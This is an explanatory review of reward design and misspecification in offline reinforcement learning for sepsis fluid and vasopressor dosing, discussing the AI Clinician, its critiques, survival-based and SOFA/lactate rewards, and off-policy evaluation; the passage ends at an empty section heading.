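# Reward misspecification in reinforcement learning for intensive care: hand-set and learned rewards

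## Learning treatment policies from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program finds a rule for choosing actions by maximising a numerical reward. Medical researchers use it to develop dynamic treatment regimes, which are rules for choosing each treatment based on the patient's condition and history so far. Much of that work concerns intensive care, where patients' conditions change by the hour and hospitals record nearly everything that happens to them. In *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, Liu, See and colleagues (2020) counted 21 such studies from 2010 to late 2019. Of these, 17 appeared in the last three years of that period and 16 dealt with drug dosing.

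Somebody has to choose the reward for a program of this kind. With the same records and learning method, rewarding survival and rewarding normal blood pressure can lead to different doses for the same patient, and there is no mathematical way to decide which dose is better medicine. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, describes the choice of reward as a bottleneck that is partly empirical and partly a matter of values. Death matters but is a sparse signal, a reward for short stays can favour sending people home too early, and any weighted mixture reflects somebody's judgment about trade-offs. Most of the evidence on how rewards go wrong comes from research on how much fluid and vasopressor to give patients with sepsis.

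### The sepsis task

Sepsis is a severe infection that leads to life-threatening organ failure. Blood vessels widen, blood pressure drops and tissues run short of oxygen. Besides giving antibiotics, doctors support the circulation mainly with intravenous fluids, which refill the vessels, and vasopressors such as norepinephrine, which tighten them and so raise the pressure. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* that fluids may restore blood flow while adding to the body's fluid burden, and that vasopressors carry competing risks.

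Lactate and the SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score come up often. Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen or the circulation is failing. *Conservative Continuous-Time Treatment Optimization* (2026) defines recovery as a lactate of at most 2 mmol/L and a mean arterial pressure of at least 65 mmHg. The SOFA score rates the failure of each organ system and adds the ratings to give a total between 0 and 24, where higher is worse.

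*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) introduced the usual form of the task, along with a system that became known as the AI Clinician. The researchers had it learn doses of fluids and vasopressors because doctors do not know the right ones. Their later reply to critics, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), lists questions that decades of research had left open: how much fluid a given patient needs, when to start a vasopressor, how to balance the two, and which targets to aim for. As a result, practice varies widely, which is bad for patients but useful for a learning program, because it can compare treatments only if similar patients received different ones.

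The researchers included adults who met the Sepsis-3 definition, which in practice means a suspected infection (an antibiotic prescription and a body fluid sent for culture) plus a SOFA score of at least 2. They used data from 24 hours before the estimated onset to 48 hours after it, divided into 4-hour steps, with at most 18 steps per patient. Each step holds 48 variables, including age, prior illness, vital signs, laboratory values and fluid balance. The researchers averaged or summed multiple readings within a step and replaced missing readings with the last available one, for a limited time. They described treatment in each step with two numbers, the total volume of fluid and the highest dose of vasopressor, with all vasopressors converted to the equivalent dose of norepinephrine. They sorted each number into five levels, one for no treatment and four for the quartiles of the doses patients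 had received.

| Level | Fluid (mL per 4 hours) | Vasopressor (µg per kg per minute) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 1–50 | 0.001–0.08 |
| 3 | 50–180 | 0.08–0.22 |
| 4 | 180–530 | 0.22–0.45 |
| 5 | over 530 | over 0.45 |

Combining five levels of one treatment with five of the other gives 25 possible choices at each step. The top levels have no upper limit, so a patient on 0.5 µg and a patient on three times as much count as receiving the same vasopressor treatment. Four-hour steps are also coarse for a patient in shock. Komorowski and colleagues acknowledge this and call the interval an initial compromise between how often the hospital took measurements and how quickly patients change.

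Most of this research uses records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The anonymised records are in an open database called MIMIC, the Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care. Of the 21 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, 15 used MIMIC-II or MIMIC-III. The third version, MIMIC-III, covers 61,532 admissions between 2001 and 2012, and MIMIC-IV covers more than 60,000 intensive care patients between 2008 and 2019. To test on different patients, some researchers use AmsterdamUMCdb, an open database of intensive care admissions in Amsterdam between 2003 and 2016. Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, found 4,404 eligible sepsis patients there. The database lacks several of the usual variables, including two clotting measures and the usual index of prior illness,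 so they had to retrain their models on the variables that both databases share.

Cohorts for the standard sepsis task vary between studies. Komorowski and colleagues drew 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III, while *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) followed their procedure and obtained 19,418 patients. From MIMIC-IV, Tan and colleagues kept 25,370 stays, while Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, kept 7,501 patients and used 1-hour steps. Two papers on sepsis in MIMIC may therefore describe rather different groups of people, which could contribute to any disagreement between their results.

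### States, rewards and Q-values

This work models treatment as a Markov decision process. At each step, the patient is in a state *s*, here the set of measurements, and the clinician takes an action *a*, here one of the 25 dose pairs. The patient then moves to a new state *s′*, with a probability that depends only on *s* and *a*, and each move has a numerical reward *r*. A trajectory is one patient's recorded sequence of states and treatments. A policy is a rule that maps each state to a treatment, and "the clinicians' policy" means what the doctors in the records tended to do.

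The assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and the treatment is a strong one. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody observes a patient's true physiological state; the record holds only intermittent readings, and a normal heart rate from 12 hours ago is poor evidence that the patient is stable now.

The aim is to maximise the return, the sum of rewards over the trajectory with later rewards counting slightly less:

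G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Sepsis studies commonly set it at 0.99, so a reward 18 steps away counts for about 83% of its undiscounted value. Komorowski and colleagues chose 0.99 so that a late death would count nearly as much as an early one.

The quantity that the program learns is the Q-value. Q(*s*, *a*) is the return to expect from giving treatment *a* in state *s* and following the policy from then on. With the right Q-values for the best policy in hand, treatment is simple: look up the state and pick the treatment with the highest number. Q-learning, the most widely used way of getting there, starts from arbitrary values and corrects them one recorded step at a time:

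Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The maximum is taken over all treatments *a′* available in the next state. The term in brackets is the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the best next treatment. The learning rate α sets how much of the gap to close. Suppose Q(*s*, *a*) is 50, there is no reward, the best treatment in the next state has a value of 70, α is 0.1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The new target is 0.99 × 70 = 69.3, the gap is 19.3, and the estimate rises to 51.93. Over thousands of patients, repeated updates let a reward at the end of a stay affect the estimates for the decisions that preceded it.

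Yu, Liu and Nemati (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, state that this procedure reaches the true optimal values if the learning rate is suitable and every pair of state and action comes up infinitely often. Hospital records fall far short of the second condition. Komorowski and colleagues reduced the problem by grouping patients' measurements into 750 clusters and treating each as one state, which still leaves 18,750 pairs of state and treatment. They solved their model by policy iteration, a method related to Q-learning that uses estimated transition probabilities. Most later work, including that of Tan and colleagues, keeps the measurements as continuous numbers and trains a neural network to estimate the Q-values.

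### Learning from records alone

Medical reinforcement learning is nearly always offline, meaning that it learns only from past records, because nobody may give a patient a bad dose just to see what happens. Pei and colleagues stress that these records show outcomes only for the treatments that clinicians gave. If no patients with mild sepsis ever received the highest vasopressor dose, the records cannot show how that dose would have affected them.

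Q-learning makes that gap dangerous because the neural network assigns a value to all 25 treatments in every state, and its values for treatments that no clinician used there are guesses. Some guesses are too high, and the update tends to select these because it takes the maximum over treatments. It then passes the inflated value back to the previous step. A program learning a game would try the overrated move, score badly and correct its estimate, but a program learning from a fixed set of records cannot test its estimates this way. Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, call this extrapolation error and note that it can occur even when the recorded decisions were all optimal.

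The usual remedy is to keep the learned policy close to recorded treatment. Komorowski and colleagues did it with a plain filter: they dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times in the training records, so their program chose only among treatments that doctors used fairly often. Conservative Q-learning, the method in Tan and colleagues, adds a penalty to the training objective instead. For each recorded state *s* and treatment *a*, the penalty is proportional to

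log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

where the sum runs over all 25 treatments. The first term grows when any treatment has a high value, and the second subtracts the value of the treatment that the patient really got. Training to make the difference small pushes down high values that no record supports and holds up the recorded ones. Other methods work on the maximum itself. Batch-constrained Q-learning takes it only over treatments that resemble recorded ones, and implicit Q-learning is built so that training never needs the value of an unrecorded treatment. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment*, give a general form of the idea, in which the policy maximises its Q-values minus a penalty for diverging from the clinicians' policy. The penalty effectively rules out any treatment that clinicians never chose in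 that state.

Pei and colleagues describe a tension between imitating clinicians and maximising reward. Pure imitation stays close to the evidence but ignores outcomes, so it can only reproduce current practice, while pure maximisation uses outcomes but drifts towards treatments that cannot be verified from the records. Conservative methods fall between the two. The closer they keep a policy to past practice, the less a bad reward can harm it and the less a good one can improve it. Zhao cautions that conservatism of any degree limits extrapolation beyond the data but cannot turn a correlation in the records into the effect of a treatment.

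### When the reward is wrong

Under conservatism, the reward also still determines every choice between treatments that clinicians do use. In an example with invented figures, a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 58 mmHg, and clinicians commonly give such patients either of two vasopressor doses. The higher dose is more likely to raise the pressure to 65 mmHg within four hours, but slightly fewer patients survive on it. The reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, given one step later. A designer may add an immediate bonus for reaching 65 mmHg.

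| | Low dose | High dose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of reaching 65 mmHg in 4 hours | 50% | 90% |
| Chance of survival | 85% | 80% |
| Q-value, survival only | **69.3** | 59.4 |
| Q-value, survival plus bonus of 20 | **79.3** | 77.4 |
| Q-value, survival plus bonus of 30 | 84.3 | **86.4** |

The survival figure for the low dose is 0.99 × (0.85 × 100 − 0.15 × 100) = 69.3, and a bonus of 20 adds half of 20, since half the patients reach the target. The patient, the drugs and the records are the same in every row. Once the bonus passes 24.75, the best treatment switches, and the optimal policy saves five fewer patients in every hundred in exchange for better monitor readings. A designer who thought a bonus of 30 was modest next to a reward of 100 would have no warning of this. Xu and colleagues observe that small changes in reward weights can change policies profoundly, and they warn in particular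 that rewarding blood pressure within a fixed band can encourage the use of drugs that raise it directly.

Reward misspecification occurs when the treatment that maximizes the reward is not the one that clinicians and patients want. It can happen in three ways, which require different remedies.

A reward can measure the wrong goal. Riachi and colleagues cite a boat-racing video game in which a program was rewarded for collecting points along the course. Because the targets reappeared after each hit, the program circled to collect them again and never finished the race. The blood pressure bonus carries a similar risk. Komorowski and colleagues cite trials of blood pressure, urine output and oxygenation as evidence that improving such short-term numbers can lead to worse long-term survival. Survival is a safer goal, but it is incomplete. Tan and colleagues point out that two survivors may differ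 greatly in complications and recovery, yet a reward that counts only deaths gives both the same score. Xu and colleagues use the term "Pyrrhic victory" for a policy that achieves survival through aggressive treatment nobody would choose if gentler care worked as well.

A reward can also express the right goal but be too sparse or too noisy to learn from. A survival reward is a single number given after as many as 18 decisions, and the program has to work out which of them contributed to the outcome. With 25 options at each step, there are about 10²⁵ possible courses of treatment, while the databases hold tens of thousands of patients. An excellent decision on the first day is scored −100 if the patient dies of something else on the third. Later outcomes are noisier, since survival at 90 days depends partly on what happens after the patient leaves intensive care. For that reason, Luo and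 colleagues replaced 90-day mortality with death in hospital, and Xu and colleagues used death before discharge from the unit. Komorowski and colleagues had defended the 90-day measure, arguing that longer-term survival is what matters to patients. Both positions are reasonable, because an outcome closer to the treatment is easier to learn from but slightly further from what people want.

A reward can also reflect something other than treatment, most often how sick the patient was to begin with. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) shows how large this influence can be, using a registry of stroke patients in South Korea rather than intensive care records. The reward was based mainly on each patient's disability three months after the stroke, and a model given only the patient's condition before treatment could account for about 70% of the variation in that disability. A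 high reward was therefore largely a sign that the patient had arrived in good condition. Sicker patients also get more intensive treatment, a pattern known as confounding by indication, so a program that treats such a reward as a measure of treatment effect may attribute to a drug what was due to the severity of the illness. The distortion would largely cancel out if the recorded state captured severity completely, because the program would then be comparing similar patients, but records do not capture it completely.

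More data helps when the reward is sparse, but not when it has the wrong goal. If the reward depends on severity of illness and the state leaves severity out, more data makes the estimate more precise but leaves it wrong. These faults can occur together, as they do with survival. It is the simplest reward, but it is an incomplete goal, arrives late, and depends heavily on how ill the patient was at the start.

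### Estimating the value of an untried policy

Researchers cannot try a new policy on patients just to see how it performs, so they estimate its value from the same kind of records it was learned from. This is called off-policy evaluation, and there are two main approaches.

Importance sampling reweights real patients. It multiplies together, over all the steps of a trajectory, the probability of the recorded treatment under the new policy divided by its probability under the clinicians' policy:

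ρ = Π π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_clinicians(aₜ | sₜ)

Patients whose treatment resembled the new policy's choices get a large weight ρ, and the others get a small one. The estimate is the weighted average of the returns. In the most common version, weighted importance sampling, the weights are divided by their sum, which makes the estimate less variable but adds some bias. The method works poorly on long trajectories. A single mismatch reduces a patient's weight to zero, and if clinicians agree with the new policy half the time at each step, only about one patient in 262,000 will match it through all 18 steps. Komorowski and colleagues softened their policy for this reason, so that it gave the recommended treatment 99% of the time and some other treatment 1% of the time. No patient's weight was then exactly zero, but patients whose treatment mostly differed from the policy's choices still had very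 small weights.

Fitted Q-evaluation, the other approach, trains a second set of Q-values for the finished policy. The update resembles Q-learning's, but uses the value of the treatment the policy would give in the next state instead of the maximum over all treatments. Averaging these values over patients' first states gives the policy's estimated return. Every patient contributes, so the estimate is more stable than with importance weighting, but its accuracy depends on the fitted Q-values, which are least reliable for treatments that clinicians seldom gave. Doubly robust estimators combine the two approaches, using importance weights to correct errors in the Q-values. All these methods estimate return in units of the reward researchers supplied, so policies trained on different rewards are hard to compare.

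## Rewards based only on survival

In 2026, Tan and colleagues still described a reward based only on survival as a widely used baseline. The best-known policy trained with such a reward is the AI Clinician. Komorowski and colleagues, who developed it, set the reward at +100 for each patient who was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care, −100 for each who was not, and 0 at the steps in between.

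### What the AI Clinician recommended

Komorowski and colleagues trained the system on 80% of their MIMIC-III admissions and kept the remaining 3,417 for testing. For each state and treatment, they counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, or to one of two end states, survival and death, and converted the counts into probabilities. Policy iteration then found the treatment in each state with the highest expected return. Grouping patients into states involves some chance, so they repeated the procedure 500 times and kept the policy with the highest 95% lower confidence bound on its estimated value. The final test used 79,073 admissions to 128 American intensive care units, from a research database that Philips runs. That database had no 90-day follow-up, so the researchers counted deaths in hospital instead.

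The AI Clinician's policy favoured less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors had given. Patients in the Philips data received vasopressors 17% of the time, but would have received them 30% of the time under the policy. Its median estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the clinicians' policy, on a scale from −100 to +100. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give roughly the recommended doses, and it rose as doses moved further above or below them.

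The link between matching doses and survival is weak evidence, because patients who got far more fluid than recommended may have been sicker to begin with. In their reply to critics, Komorowski and colleagues also pointed out that the plot averaged each patient's differences from the recommended doses, so a patient who got a litre too much and then a litre too little counted as a perfect match.

The estimated value of 84.5 is also hard to believe because it implies that almost no patients would die, in a population where 16.4% died in hospital. With a discount factor of 0.99, a survivor whose trajectory lasts 18 steps contributes 100 × 0.99¹⁷ = 84.3 to the average, and one with 14 steps, about the average length in MIMIC-III, contributes 87.8. Better doses of fluid and vasopressor could not plausibly save nearly everyone. Importance sampling probably put most of the weight on a few patients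 who survived. The reported interquartile range of 84.3 to 87.7 fits that explanation, since its ends almost exactly match the values for survivors with 18 and 14 steps.

### The critique and the reply

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) published the best-known criticism within months, in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They began with a plot in the original paper that included a "zero-drug" policy, which never gives fluids or vasopressors. In most of the 500 runs, this policy scored higher than the doctors.

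To investigate, Jeter and colleagues rebuilt the system with 5,366 MIMIC-III patients who had all received both treatments, and used 1-hour steps. These patients were much sicker, and 40% died. The best learned policy had an estimated value of about 40, which corresponds to roughly 30% mortality, so by this estimate it again did better than the doctors. They then plotted its recommendations for one patient. Between hours 20 and 35, the patient's mean arterial pressure was below 65 mmHg for much of the time, and the policy recommended no treatment.

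They attributed this partly to the reward. Fluids and vasopressors act on blood pressure within minutes or hours but do not cure the infection, so a program that receives no short-term reward may never learn to treat low pressure. They also worried about the opposite mistake, giving vasopressors to patients with normal pressure. Four-hour steps make that more likely because a patient's pressure can collapse and recover on a vasopressor within one step, and the summary of that step may then show normal pressure alongside a dose of the drug.

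Komorowski and colleagues answered that the rebuilt system used a different model and a small fraction of their patients, and that one trajectory proves little. They also thought the patient was an odd choice, because the doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 mmHg for more than 10 hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests they had a reason that is missing from the records. They added that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, so it can hardly have learned to withhold it. They defended treating patients with normal pressure by arguing that an early low dose might spare them excess fluid, and cited a randomised trial in which early norepinephrine improved control of shock.

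The reply is persuasive about the single patient but less reassuring about the zero-drug policy. Komorowski and colleagues explained that importance sampling values such a policy using only patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. That accounts for the high score, but it also means that their method, which produced the 84.5, can rate a policy highly because of which patients happen to match it.

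### Crediting one outcome to many decisions

In *Trajectory Inspection*, Ji, Oberst and colleagues (2020) improved on Jeter and colleagues' test by running the published code on 20,090 admissions that met the original criteria. They looked for states where the policy recommended something doctors almost never did, used the model to simulate what would happen next, and compared the simulations with the patients' medical notes.

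One such patient was recovering well from heart bypass surgery. For patients in her state, doctors most often gave 30 mL of fluid, just enough to keep the line open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 mL and a vasopressor dose of 0.13 µg per kg per minute. Doctors had chosen that combination for only 6 patients in that state, and all 6 survived. Of the 161 patients who got the usual treatment, 148 survived and 13 died. With a reward of ±100, the rare treatment averages 100 and the usual one about 84, so the rare one looks better. But if every patient had the same 92% chance of survival under either treatment, all 6 would still survive about 60% of the time.

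There were other cases like this one. Ji and colleagues examined the 100 states where doctors had least often chosen the treatment the policy recommended. On average, the records held 6.4 examples of that treatment per state, compared with 154.5 of the most common treatment. Doctors usually gave no vasopressor in 99 of those states, but the policy recommended one in 87, often at a high dose. The original filter had removed transitions with fewer than five examples, which is a very low threshold for an outcome as noisy as death.

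Detecting a small difference in survival takes many patients. A conventional trial would need about 5,800 patients in each group to detect a rise in 90-day survival from 81% to 83%. The AI Clinician had roughly ten recorded steps for each of its 18,750 pairs of state and treatment. This comparison is slightly unfair because policy iteration passes values back from state to state, and patients who reach the same state by different routes all help to estimate its value. But the program still has to estimate how each treatment changes the chance of reaching a good state, and it has only a handful of patients for estimating the effect of a rare treatment.

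Differences between patients weaken the signal further. Suppose a robust patient has a 97% chance of survival with good care and 95% with poor care, while a very sick patient has 30% and 20%. Ignoring discounting, poor care for the robust patient returns 90 on average and good care for the sick patient returns −40. Better care adds only 4 points for the robust patient and 20 for the sick one, so the gap of 130 comes from the patients' prognoses. Rhee measured the same influence of prognosis in stroke patients. The outcome-only reward did worst in the comparison by Xu and colleagues.

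### What survival leaves out

A binary reward scores all survivors alike, and, as Riachi and colleagues note, it cannot represent secondary aims such as a shorter stay or lower cost. Luo and colleagues call it an oversimplification that omits the risk of deterioration and how fast the disease progresses. Survivors of sepsis also face a high risk of readmission and a shorter life expectancy, so their condition at discharge matters even if the only goal is to prolong life.

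If two treatments or doses lead to the same survival, the reward gives no reason to prefer the gentler one, and random error in the estimates determines the choice. Ji and colleagues warned that the fluid recommended for the bypass patient would probably have raised her risk of fluid in the lungs. She might well have survived that, and the reward would then have included no penalty for it.

### Which deaths to count

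A reward based on survival also needs to specify when survival is measured. In the MIMIC-III patients that Komorowski and colleagues used, this choice changes the death count by a factor of two and a half.

| Measure | Patients who died | Approximate number out of 17,083 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death in intensive care | 7.4% | 1,260 |
| Death in hospital | 11.3% | 1,930 |
| Death within 90 days | 18.9% | 3,230 |

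About 60% of the deaths within 90 days happened after the patient had left intensive care. Xu and colleagues argue that a program should be judged only on outcomes it can control. If it is penalised for a death 60 days after discharge, they say, it may learn that stabilising and discharging the patient was a mistake.

Late deaths unrelated to earlier treatment add noise to every option about equally, which slows learning but does not favour one dose over another. Late deaths cause bias when they are more common after certain treatments because of the kind of patient who gets them. A short horizon is also biased, because it counts patients as successes if they leave the unit alive but die on an ordinary ward two days later, or if their kidneys slowly fail after too much fluid. For a question about fluids, whose harms can take weeks to appear, the longer horizon seems worth some noise.

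The AI Clinician's data stopped while many patients were still in intensive care, and the method assigned them their 90-day outcome at that point, as if their stay had ended. Ji and colleagues found that the model therefore predicted that stays would end too early. In 52.8% of the simulated stays that ended in discharge and survival, the patient was still on a vasopressor at the end, compared with 4.9% of such stays in the recorded data. Doctors normally wean patients off these drugs and watch them before discharge, but the survival reward did not penalise skipping that step.

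Deaths after doctors and families decide to stop treatment are harder to handle. Because such decisions no longer aim at survival, Komorowski and colleagues excluded patients who had received a vasopressor, were no longer on it when the data ended, and died within the next 24 hours. This rule misses later decisions. Ji and colleagues describe a man with advanced lung cancer who moved to comfort care 12 days after his recorded trajectory ended and died soon afterwards. His death counted as −100 against the fluids and vasopressors he had received almost two weeks earlier. Every simulation of the learned policy from his first recorded state ended in survival, although neither fluids nor vasopressors would have treated the tumour.

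The rule also selects patients by their outcome. It excludes patients who died within a day of doctors stopping a vasopressor, even if stopping was a mistake, but keeps those who lived. Stopping vasopressors will therefore look somewhat safer in the remaining records than it really was.

### How discounting rewards delay

The discount factor changes what a survival reward measures. With a factor of 0.99, a death at step 6 is worth −100 × 0.99⁵ = −95.1, and a death at step 18 is worth −84.3. Postponing a certain death by two days therefore earns 10.8 points. For survivors, delay lowers the reward because the +100 also shrinks with time. The following invented example compares a course of treatment that settles the outcome by step 6 with one that takes until step 18.

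| | Ends at step 6 | Ends at step 18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return if the patient dies | −95.1 | −84.3 |
| Return if the patient survives | +95.1 | +84.3 |
| Very sick patient: chance of survival | 20% | 17% |
| Very sick patient: expected return | −57.1 | **−55.6** |
| Less sick patient: chance of survival | 90% | 93% |
| Less sick patient: expected return | **76.1** | 72.5 |

In both cases the program picks the treatment that saves three fewer patients in every hundred. It picks the slower treatment for the very sick patient and the faster one for the less sick patient. A doctor might accept a slower recovery to save three more patients in every hundred, but few would accept three more deaths for a faster recovery.

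In the AI Clinician the effect is limited, because all trajectories end within about three days and a death on day 60 has the same discount as one just after the window closes. The effect could be much larger with shorter time steps, because the discount factor applies per step rather than per hour. With 1-hour steps and the same factor of 0.99, a death at hour 72 would score only −49. Scoring death as 0 instead of −100 removes the gain from postponing it, though quick recoveries still score higher than slow ones. A discount factor of 1 removes both effects. The sum of rewards stays finite when trajectories are short, but the usual proofs that Q-learning converges rely on a factor below 1.

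### The case for survival

Despite all this, the case for a survival reward is fairly strong. Riachi and colleagues call binary rewards "simpler and less prone to misspecification" than rewards built on the SOFA score, while acknowledging that they need more data and make estimates of a policy's value more variable. The designer does not have to decide how many points of blood pressure equal one unit of lactate. Death is also hard to fake. A drug can correct the number on a monitor without helping the patient, but no dose makes a dead patient count as alive at 90 days. (A reward for leaving intensive care alive is easier to game, since an early discharge can move a death out of sight.)

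Trials have also used survival to test other targets. Komorowski and colleagues point to randomised trials that found no difference in mortality between different blood pressure targets in sepsis. This is a problem for the short-term reward that Jeter and colleagues wanted. Komorowski and colleagues add that experienced doctors often warn junior colleagues against treating the numbers instead of the patient, for instance by giving repeated fluids to improve blood pressure and urine output when this harms the organs later.

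Most of the AI Clinician's faults came from too few patients, a short window and an unreliable estimate of value, and a different goal would not have fixed them. A reward based on survival still needs something added to distinguish between survivors. But replacing survival with a blood pressure target means giving up a goal that nearly everyone shares for one whose connection to survival is uncertain.

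### Learning from the risk at each step

Nanayakkara (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning For Survival*, kept survival as the goal and changed how the program learns about it. The method begins with the hazard *h*(*s*, *a*), the probability that a patient in state *s* who receives treatment *a* will die within the next step. The chance of leaving intensive care alive is the product of the chances of surviving each step. A patient who faces risks of 2%, 5% and 1% over three steps before release has a chance of 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 92%. The survival Q-value follows the same logic:

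Q_S(s, a) = (1 − h(s, a)) × E[ max Q_S(s′, a′) ]

Here E is the average over possible next states, and the value is 1 at release and 0 at death. This amounts to Q-learning with a reward of 1 for release, no other rewards, and the chance of surviving the step in place of the discount factor. Every step carries some information about risk, not just the last. Delay alone does not change the value, because death scores 0 whenever it comes and a longer stay lowers the value only by adding risk. In principle, a doctor can also read the result as a probability of survival.

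Nanayakkara tested this on 18,472 MIMIC-III patients, of whom 1,828 died in intensive care, using 1-hour steps and nine combinations of fluid and vasopressor. The test compared it with an ordinary policy that used rewards of +1 for release and −1 for death. After both sets of values were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the ordinary policy's median value was above 0.75 even in the last 24 hours before a death, as though those patients were doing well. The survival Q-values separated dying patients from survivors much more clearly, but some of that separation is built in because the method includes a neural network trained specifically to recognise imminent death.

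Only 0.07% of the hourly states were death states, so Nanayakkara oversampled non-survivors when training that network. Without a correction, this makes the network overestimate the probability of death, and the values are then better read as a ranking of patients than as probabilities.

The recommended treatments are harder to interpret. Doctors gave vasopressors less often as death approached, perhaps because families had decided to stop aggressive treatment. The policy trained on the survival objective also recommended them less often, although it had no information about such decisions, and Nanayakkara could not explain why. The ordinary policy recommended them more often as death approached. The survival policy recommended neither fluids nor vasopressors in 60% of states, while doctors gave neither in 28%. This may be sensible restraint or a result of confounding by indication in the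 records used to train the hazard network. Nanayakkara does not claim that the policy is better than the doctors' own. The objective also still gives the same value to every patient who leaves intensive care alive.

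## Rewards built from severity scores and laboratory values

A survival reward arrives late and is the same for every survivor. Designers usually address this by adding intermediate rewards, given at each step when the patient's measurements improve. They then have to decide how much each measurement is worth compared with a life, and the formulas in use imply some odd trade-offs.

### The SOFA and lactate reward

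Raghu, Komorowski and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, introduced a formula that researchers still use. They trained a neural network on 17,898 MIMIC-III patients with the usual 4-hour steps and 25 treatments. At each step before the last, the reward was

r = −0.025 × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] − 0.125 × (change in SOFA) − 2 × tanh(change in lactate)

The bracket equals 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Tanh maps any number to between −1 and 1. It leaves small changes almost as they are (0.1 stays 0.1), but turns 1 into 0.76 and 4 into 0.999. At the last step, the reward was +15 if the patient survived intensive care and −15 if not.

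Raghu and colleagues chose SOFA and lactate as indicators of a patient's overall health. They tried several sets of constants and settled on these so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the reward for the outcome. They added tanh because the largest changes in lactate were far larger than the average change.

The following invented patient arrives with low blood pressure, and her doctors start norepinephrine in the first four hours.

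| Hour | SOFA | Lactate (mmol/L) | Reward from SOFA | Reward from lactate | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 7 | 3.0 | | | |
| 4 | 9 | 4.0 | −0.25 | −1.52 | −1.77 |
| 8 | 9 | 3.5 | −0.025 | +0.92 | +0.90 |
| 12 | 8 | 2.5 | +0.125 | +1.52 | +1.65 |
| 16 | 6 | 2.0 | +0.25 | +0.92 | +1.17 |
| Leaves alive | | | | | +15 |

The patient's undiscounted return is 16.95. It would have been −13.05 if she had died at the end. The four steps before the outcome contributed 1.95, with 1.85 from lactate and only 0.10 from SOFA.

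Recent papers still use the formula. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) applies it to sepsis with weights that clinicians set. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) keeps the 2017 constants and the 15 points for survival or death, and adds a penalty of 10 for breaking sepsis guidelines. It uses this reward to train a language model that prescribes treatment inside a simulator.

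### What the constants imply

This reward depends mostly on lactate, although people often call it SOFA-based. A rise in lactate of 1 mmol/L lowers the reward by 1.52. SOFA would have to rise by 12 points, half the scale, to lower it as much. A patient whose SOFA score rises by 12 has gone from moderately ill to multiple organ failure, while a lactate rise of 1 mmol/L is fairly common in sepsis.

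Survival and death differ by 30 points in this reward, so, ignoring discounting, each percentage point of survival adds 0.3 points. Lowering lactate by 1 mmol/L therefore adds about as much reward as raising survival by 5 percentage points, and lowering SOFA by one point adds about as much as raising survival by 0.4 percentage points. If two treatments differ only in survival and their effect on lactate, a program that maximises this reward will choose the one that lowers lactate by 1 mmol/L even if the other saves four more patients in every hundred. A fall in lactate often accompanies recovery, but the 15 points for survival already count the recovery.

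The form of the equation matters as well as the constants. Raghu and colleagues wanted to penalise high SOFA scores as well as rising ones, but their formula barely penalises high scores. The penalty is 0.025 per step whether a patient's score stays at 2 or at 20. The lactate term does not depend on the level either, so a rise from 0.8 to 1.8, both normal values, is penalised as much as a rise from 5 to 6.

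Because tanh compresses large changes, the reward also depends on how fast a change happens. If lactate falls from 6 to 2 in a single step, the reward is 2.00. If it falls by 1 in each of four steps, the total reward is 6.09. Slow clearance is thus rewarded about three times as much as fast clearance, although doctors would prefer fast clearance. The timing of blood tests has the same effect. When the last reading is carried forward, a gradual fall that nobody measured for 12 hours enters the data as one large drop and receives a smaller reward. If lactate rises quickly and then falls slowly back to its starting level, the total reward is positive. Potential-based shaping can prevent this.

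These are properties of the formula, and none of the papers that use it reports a policy that exploits them. Doctors cannot control lactate precisely enough for slow clearance to be an easy strategy. A more practical problem is that the intermediate rewards leave much of the original difficulty unresolved. When Luo and colleagues trained a model to estimate returns under this reward, its errors had a peak at around 15, which suggests that it often failed to predict whether the patient would live.

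Other weights imply a different trade-off between SOFA and survival. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TECM*, studied doses of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, in patients with sepsis after surgery. Their reward was the fall in SOFA over each step, with −15 for death. One point of SOFA was therefore worth about 7 percentage points of survival, sixteen times its value in the 2017 formula. Both rewards gave −15 for death, so they would look similar to a reader who compared only that number.

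Liu and colleagues also object that SOFA is too crude to measure a response to treatment. Platelet counts of 102 and 149 both score 1, while a count of 99 scores 2, so a trivial drop from 102 to 99 changes the reward but a large drop from 149 to 102 does not. They replaced the score's steps with smooth curves so that the reward reflects small improvements, but this doesn't determine how much a point should be worth.

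### When treatment counts as illness

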